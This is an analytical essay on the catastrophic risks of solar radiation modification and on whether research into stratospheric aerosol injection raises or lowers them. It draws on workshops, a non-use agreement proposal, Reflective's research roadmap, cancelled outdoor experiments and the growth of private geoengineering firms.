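In March 2023 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge held a workshop on how SRM and climate change contribute to global catastrophic risk. Some of the participants had spent the previous winter writing scenarios of SRM between 2030 and 2050, with instructions to concentrate on dangerous ones. They then discussed the scenarios in small groups.

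Futerman and Beard, in *Report of a workshop on Managing the contribution of Solar Radiation Modification*, decline to judge whether SRM would raise or lower the risk of global catastrophe. Participants thought it could do either, depending on facts about the climate, the technology and politics that nobody yet knew. Every plausible route to catastrophe that they discussed involved a war or rising tension between states, a termination shock, or catastrophic climate change. The main way SRM could lower the risk was by reducing the damage from warming, and some participants thought this might turn out to be its largest effect.

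The workshop was better suited to identifying dangers than to comparing them. The organisers had asked for catastrophic scenarios, so the longer list of ways SRM could go wrong does not show that it is more likely to do harm than good, as Futerman and Beard acknowledge. Participants also said little about how extreme warming or a termination shock would kill people on a global scale, which Futerman and Beard attribute partly to a lack of research. Nobody can compare the two dangers without knowing this.

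The United Nations has not made the comparison either. The summary of UNEP's May 2026 working paper on SRM, which de Richter (2026) posted to an online discussion group, lists unintended consequences, abrupt termination and uneven regional effects among the unresolved risks, but does not weigh them against the warming SRM would offset. *Limiting Overshoot*, published four months later, describes the dangers of passing 1.5°C but does not mention SRM. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change plans to include an analysis of SRM in its next major reports, due by 2029.

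## Does research make a catastrophe more or less likely?

Research could supply some of the evidence needed to compare the dangers of SAI with those of warming. But it could also make SAI easier to deploy and harder to reject, which critics think is reason enough to stop the research. Supporters and critics both want to prevent a disaster, and they disagree mostly about what governments would do with or without the knowledge.

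### Why ignorance might be dangerous

In 2019, the United Nations Environment Assembly failed to agree on an assessment. Keith (2019), a physicist then at Harvard who had worked on SRM for many years, argued afterward that leaders who avoided debate and research might be raising the risk of misuse later.

A government would not need to know much more than scientists already do to start solar radiation management. Volcanoes have shown that sulfate cools the planet, and Smith and Wagner have published an outline design for an aircraft that could deliver it. If all research stopped now, a desperate government in the 2040s could still build a fleet, but it would have to choose a dose using models that disagree by a factor of two about how much cooling a tonne of sulfur produces.

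An emergency could lead a government to begin solar radiation management before scientists can advise it properly. Developing the aircraft would take about seven years, or less in a crash programme, while Reflective estimates that scientists need at least ten years to give well-informed advice on whether to begin. If a government started both efforts on the same day, the aircraft would be ready about three years before the advice. A leader who had promised relief from deadly heat would be tempted to use them without waiting.

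The Royal Society concluded in 2025 that an informed, globally coordinated SRM programme could ease many effects of climate change, while one without due diligence could make some regional changes worse. It also found that some of the uncertainty about SRM's effects comes from long-standing flaws in how climate models simulate winds and rainfall. Scientists would have to fix these flaws to predict regional climate with or without SRM, so research on SRM alone would not be enough to resolve the uncertainty.

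Research might also show that SAI is unusable. Bodansky and Parker (2021), in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention*, looked for precedents to test the fear that even harmless experiments lead towards deployment. One was ocean iron fertilisation, in which ships spread iron on the sea to feed plankton that take up carbon dioxide. Scientists ran about a dozen experiments at sea between 1993 and 2009. The plankton bloomed, but less carbon sank than enthusiasts had hoped. No government deployed the method, partly because of these results and partly because governments had restricted it under a treaty on marine pollution.

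Their other case was Britain, which paid for SRM research in the 2010s. Its emissions fell by about a quarter over that decade, and in 2019 Parliament set a legal target of net zero. A country can evidently fund SRM research and still cut emissions, though this research was so small that few ministers or voters probably noticed it.

So far SRM research has ruled out some designs, such as cooling only one hemisphere, without ruling out the technique.

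Published research would make it harder to deceive other governments. Outsiders could detect a covert sulfur programme partly because scientists already know what to look for in satellite data. An operator who denied that injecting sulfur into only one hemisphere could harm Africa would have to explain away published simulations. However, a hostile government could also learn from the same papers which hemisphere to cool.

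### How research could raise the risk

The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational decision-maker should never expect free evidence to leave them worse off. But his proof assumes a single decision-maker, and many governments could make decisions about SAI.

Suppose SAI is equally likely to save 20 million lives or cause 100 million deaths. Without research, a careful government would refuse to use it, since it would cause a net 40 million deaths on average. If research reliably showed which outcome to expect, the government would use SAI only in the good case, saving 10 million lives on average. But the research might also enable a less careful government to use SAI despite a bad result. If the chance of this after a bad result were above 20 per cent, the research would cause more deaths than it prevented on average.

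Doing no research is also risky. If it left a 10 per cent chance that someone would deploy SAI blindly, expected deaths from doing no research would be 4 million, and the break-even chance would rise from 20 to 28 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show where the two sides disagree. Keith fears blind deployment, while opponents of research fear that the people and equipment it brings together will create pressure to deploy whatever the results are.

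There is some evidence that such a constituency is forming. In October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for the Global Risk and Stabilization Summit, organised by Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies (ARC), a programme of the American non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy. According to the announcement in SRM360's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit 2026*, one purpose was to build the networks needed to grow the field "by orders of magnitude" in money and people by 2035. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that the field remains deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

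Martin, Elliott and van Osdol (2026) explained the strategy a few days earlier in *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026*. They argued that if philanthropists pay for early science and demonstrations, larger foundations will probably follow and eventually push governments to "mobilize the resources and authority that deployment would require". This is very close to the process that critics describe, in which money for science leads step by step to support for use. It is not a plan to deploy SAI, though, because ARC works on several kinds of climate emergency and says it wants to give society options.

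Whitney Peterson and Shuchi Talati of DSG, a non-profit that works on SRM governance, attended the summit. In DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, they welcomed the wider interest but noticed that some people were pushing to speed up the field with fewer constraints. Participants from the Global South were a small share of those present, although ARC's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit* had advertised travel money for them.

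Research would create a much smaller lobby than deployment would. Reflective's minimum research budget is about $37 million a year, while a programme that cooled the planet by 1°C would spend more than 400 times as much. The pressure to continue would probably become serious once companies had contracts for aircraft.

### Disagreements that evidence cannot settle

Even excellent science might not lead to agreement on who should control SAI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, is spending £56.8 million on climate cooling research, including studies of governance. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three two-day crisis simulations in which 35 academics, campaigners and policy experts played governments and other parties. None of the three groups agreed on a framework for governing SAI.

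In the two-day role-play of treaty negotiations, rivalry and sovereignty influenced the players more than the climate did. Players acting for governments exploited the vague line between research and deployment to protect experiments at home, and they often overlooked the people playing scientists. Players whose countries could not check evidence themselves negotiated from a weaker position. Role-players may be more combative than diplomats, and two days is a short time to write a treaty, but the result fits the earlier exercise on Arctic injection, in which players also fell back on existing rivalries.

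The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) describes four scenarios for 2036. In one, a country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and research on monitoring could help because nobody can verify the accusation. Such research would help less in a second scenario, where a company is about to run a large outdoor test and governments have to decide whether to allow it.

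Many opponents have objections that no experiment could answer. A paper that Simmens (2026) circulated in *Why do actors oppose the development and use of solar Geoengineering technologies* sorts the reasons for opposition into eight categories. Research could directly address only the worry about risks and uncertainties, and perhaps some of the worry about delayed emission cuts. The other reasons include injustice, hubris and the belief that nobody could govern SRM. The climate scientist Mike MacCracken replied that these objections applied to old schemes to remake the climate for profit, whereas SRM would try to keep it close to its natural state. That may answer the charge of hubris, but not the question of who would control SRM.

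### The proposal for a non-use agreement

In *Solar geoengineering*, Biermann, Oomen and colleagues (2022) make the fullest case for stopping. They argue that fair control of SAI would require giving the most vulnerable countries a collective veto, and they see little sign that powerful states would accept one. The United Nations General Assembly cannot bind its members, and the Security Council cannot act against its five permanent members. Biermann and colleagues also expect energy companies to use the prospect of SRM to argue for delaying emissions cuts.

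They propose an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering, whose signatories would promise to:

- stop their funding agencies from supporting the development of SRM technology
- ban outdoor experiments with it
- refuse patents for it, including patents for converting aircraft
- never deploy it, even if someone else develops it
- oppose treating planetary SRM as a policy option in international bodies, including in assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

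The agreement would still allow climate modelling and general atmospheric research. But Biermann and colleagues expect that if governments promise not to use SRM, there will be less incentive to study it, and they consider this an advantage.

A ban would bind only the countries that signed it. Biermann and colleagues think that even a partial coalition would deter funders and could win votes in international bodies. They note that bans on biological and chemical weapons have not held back legitimate science. But the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Hundreds of aircraft would be much harder to hide than laboratories, so the comparison gives more reason to trust a ban on deployment than a ban on development.

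*The Fight To Stop Research Into a Cheap, Effective Backup Plan*, an article in the libertarian American magazine Reason, replies that SRM research is no harder to govern than the early work on genetic modification. It points out that Harvard's balloon project had an independent advisory committee and that a fund pays for modelling teams in Bangladesh, South Africa, Argentina and the Philippines. This is a fair defence of research, but it doesn't address the main worry of Biermann and colleagues, which is that nobody could govern deployment.

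Some supporters of the non-use agreement study SRM themselves. In Legal Planet's *Should there be a non-use agreement on solar geoengineering?* (2023), a scholar who has worked on the subject for a decade explains why they signed, and admits that the campaign might appear to speak for vulnerable people without having consulted them.

The five promises also don't stop a private company from raising money. The agreement would hurt such a company by denying it patents and customers, but only in the countries that signed, and the states most able to deploy SAI would have the least reason to sign.

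### From security research to delay

In his 2018 paper, Halstead was unsure whether SAI research was justifiable but made a tentative case for studying its security risks. He later argued in *The case for delaying solar geoengineering research* that research should wait at least a few decades.

He reasoned that SAI would alter the weather everywhere and that countries would blame it for their disasters. All the major powers would therefore have to agree to it, and they would do so only when warming was hurting all of them, probably at 3 to 4°C. He thought Russia would block it before then because moderate warming might help its economy. Since 4°C was at least 50 years away even with very high emissions, he saw no benefit in research now, and two drawbacks.

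Research could weaken emission cuts or lead to a dangerous discovery. Keith had discussed a type of nanoparticle that would stay aloft much longer than sulfate and could in theory cause an ice age. Halstead doubted that anyone could use it as a doomsday weapon but feared that further research might uncover worse technologies. He proposed waiting to see how emission cuts went and, if they failed, starting research around 2050, which would leave 20 years to prepare.

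The case for delay depends heavily on the claim that every major power would have to consent, but Horton and colleagues concluded that the United States and China could together deploy SAI regardless of Russia's position. A smaller group might also start a limited programme in the Arctic long before warming reached 4°C.

Halstead's 20 years would also leave little time. On Reflective's fastest schedule, research begun in 2050 would give an answer in 2060. If governments then needed seven years to develop aircraft, flights would start in about 2067. On Smith and Wagner's schedule, the planet would be only 0.3°C cooler by about 2081. Developing the aircraft during the research would save time, but governments would then be building the fleet before they knew whether to use it.

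Current policies would lead to about 2.6°C of warming by 2100. If Halstead is right about when states would agree to use SAI, they may not use it this century and may lose nothing by delaying research. If he is wrong and research is delayed, someone will have only today's evidence when deciding whether to use it.

### Different research, different dangers

"Research" covers activities with very different effects on the risk of catastrophe:

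| Kind of research | Dangers it could reduce | Dangers it could increase |
|---|---|---|
| Climate and crop modelling | Drought from a badly designed programme | Slower emission cuts, if governments build SRM into their plans |
| Laboratory work and small outdoor experiments | Unforeseen ozone loss, wrong doses | A sense that deployment is coming |
| New particles | Heating of the stratosphere, ozone loss | Cooling that is hard to stop, if the particles last longer |
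| Aircraft and release equipment | A long interruption, if it leads to spare fleets | Unilateral deployment, overcooling |
| Monitoring | Secret programmes, disputes about who did what | False accusations, if readings are wrong |
| Governance and security studies | War over deployment | Hostile uses, if studies suggest them |

The hardest choice is whether to research aircraft. Parker and Irvine argue that termination shock would be fairly easy to prevent, but their argument depends on several countries having spare aircraft, which someone would first have to design. The same design would also let more states deploy solar radiation management alone.

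The unilateralist's curse illustrates the trade-off. If two governments were capable of deploying a harmful programme, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly doing so, the chance of at least one mistake would be 19 per cent. If better science halved each government's chance of error, the combined chance would fall to about 10 per cent. But if research on equipment also doubled the number of capable governments to four, the combined chance would return to about 19 per cent.

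Monitoring and studies of governance offer the best balance of benefit and risk, because they address the dangers of conflict and secrecy without making it easier to put aerosol in the air. Modelling is nearly as safe, though its results could make people complacent about emissions.

### What Reflective's plan would achieve

The most detailed plan for SAI research is Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, published in September 2026. It contains 45 activities arranged in phases, on the model of clinical trials:

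| Phase | Time | Cost | Expected cut in uncertainty about cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: models, laboratory work and existing data | 2–3 years | $30–75 million | |
| 1: small releases, about 10 tonnes of sulfur dioxide in total | 4–8 years | $70–150 million | about 25% |
| 2: a larger, sustained release to track particles around the globe | 4–11 years | $270 million–1.14 billion | about two-thirds |
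| 3: slow, monitored cooling | ongoing | no estimate | |

Together, the first three phases would take 10 to 22 years and cost between $370 million and nearly $1.4 billion.

Gruener attributes about 40 per cent of the difference between models' cooling estimates to how particles form and grow, which Phase 1 would observe directly. If the current estimate is that 1°C of cooling needs 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, narrowing that range by a quarter would give 9 to 15 million. After Phase 2, the range would be about 11 to 13 million.

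Knowing the dose more precisely would help operators avoid cooling too much and would improve estimates of ozone loss, but it would do less to reduce the risk of famine. Reflective also plans to study monsoons, crops and the Atlantic circulation, using models because releases this small cannot change rainfall. Reflective says the roadmap does not replace work on governance, which has to happen at the same time.

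The plan's main safeguard is a pair of checkpoints, one before Phase 2 and one before Phase 3. Research would continue only if projections had improved, they pointed to a scenario that would reduce climate risks, and the next phase could responsibly resolve doubts that still mattered. Reflective wants independent people to set the criteria and judge the results, but nobody has yet done so. A failed check could also lead researchers to repeat the work, so the checkpoints might never end a programme with determined backers.

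### The experiments that opponents stopped

Outdoor experiments have provoked the strongest opposition, although their direct effects are tiny. Harvard's SCoPEx project would have released about a kilogram of material from a balloon to study how particles spread and react in the stratosphere. One flight of Smith and Wagner's aircraft would release 50,000 times as much. Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* (2021) describes the objections of the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, and of Swedish environmental groups. The team postponed its Swedish flight, then cancelled the project in March 2024.

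Other projects ended in similar ways. The organisers of SPICE, a British test of a tethered balloon, cancelled it in 2012 after an undisclosed conflict of interest over a patent came to light. In 2024 the University of Washington stopped spraying sea salt in Alameda, California, after the city council raised concerns. By contrast, a small British project put 400 grams of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere in 2022. The press reported it only months later, and it seems to have produced no peer-reviewed results.

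These cases could teach researchers the bad lesson that secrecy works better than consultation. But the Australian project to shade the Great Barrier Reef has been openly spraying sea salt since 2020. Australians already want to protect the reef, and this may matter more than how much salt the project releases.

ARIA is the main test of whether a government can run outdoor research openly. Five of its projects plan outdoor work, which can go ahead only if each project meets rules on safety and consultation. One will expose mineral dusts to the stratosphere without releasing any, which gives opponents less to object to. It could answer some of the chemistry questions that SCoPEx left open.

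European institutions have tried to separate research from deployment. In 2026, the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment but not on research, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* (2026). *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (Erbach, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, covers ways to govern that research.

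By October 2025, however, four American states had passed laws against SRM, weather control or releasing chemicals into the atmosphere, and legislators had proposed similar laws in 30 more. Tennessee passed the first in April 2024, a month after Harvard cancelled SCoPEx, so these laws did not cause that cancellation. They could stop a university from running an open experiment in those states, but they could not keep out particles released elsewhere.

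### Have less open actors taken over?

Some defenders of public research argue that blocking it leaves the field to people who are accountable to no one. Money has moved in that direction. E&E News' *Betting on climate failure, these investors could earn billions* counted more than $115.8 million invested in nine start-ups, nearly two-thirds of it in Stardust. According to SRM360, this makes Stardust, a for-profit company, the largest single recipient of funding in a field otherwise led by non-profits and public institutions. Its $75 million is roughly equal to the funding for ARIA's whole programme. Politico's *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months* reported that the company had not disclosed its lobbying, though a representative said it would file the required forms.

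The timing does not show that cancelled public research caused this. Stardust's founders started the company in 2023, before SCoPEx ended, and came from Israel's government physics laboratories, not from Harvard. Public research has also grown. Funding for the whole field rose more than tenfold between 2020 and 2025, according to *Who funds and who pays* (Sanborn and Sapinski, 2026), a study for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is critical of geoengineering. Most private donors had ties to the technology industry. Private money seems to have followed the general rise in interest.

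At least one private company, Make Sunsets, has moved because of a ban, leaving Mexico for the United States. Its balloons have released roughly a hundred times as much material as SCoPEx would have, and scientists have learned almost nothing from them. Ocean fertilisation is a similar case. In 2012, three years after the last big scientific experiment, an American businessman helped to dump about 100 tonnes of iron compounds off western Canada. But he had commercial plans before the restrictions, so he might have done it anyway.

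The clearest drawback of stopping public experiments is the lack of independent measurements. The effect of solid particles on ozone remains one of the largest unknowns about SAI, and SCoPEx could have begun to study it in the stratosphere in the early 2020s. Stardust's scientists are now among the main researchers on that question, and they have published some of their results. But governments that want to check the company's claims will need researchers who do not work for it.
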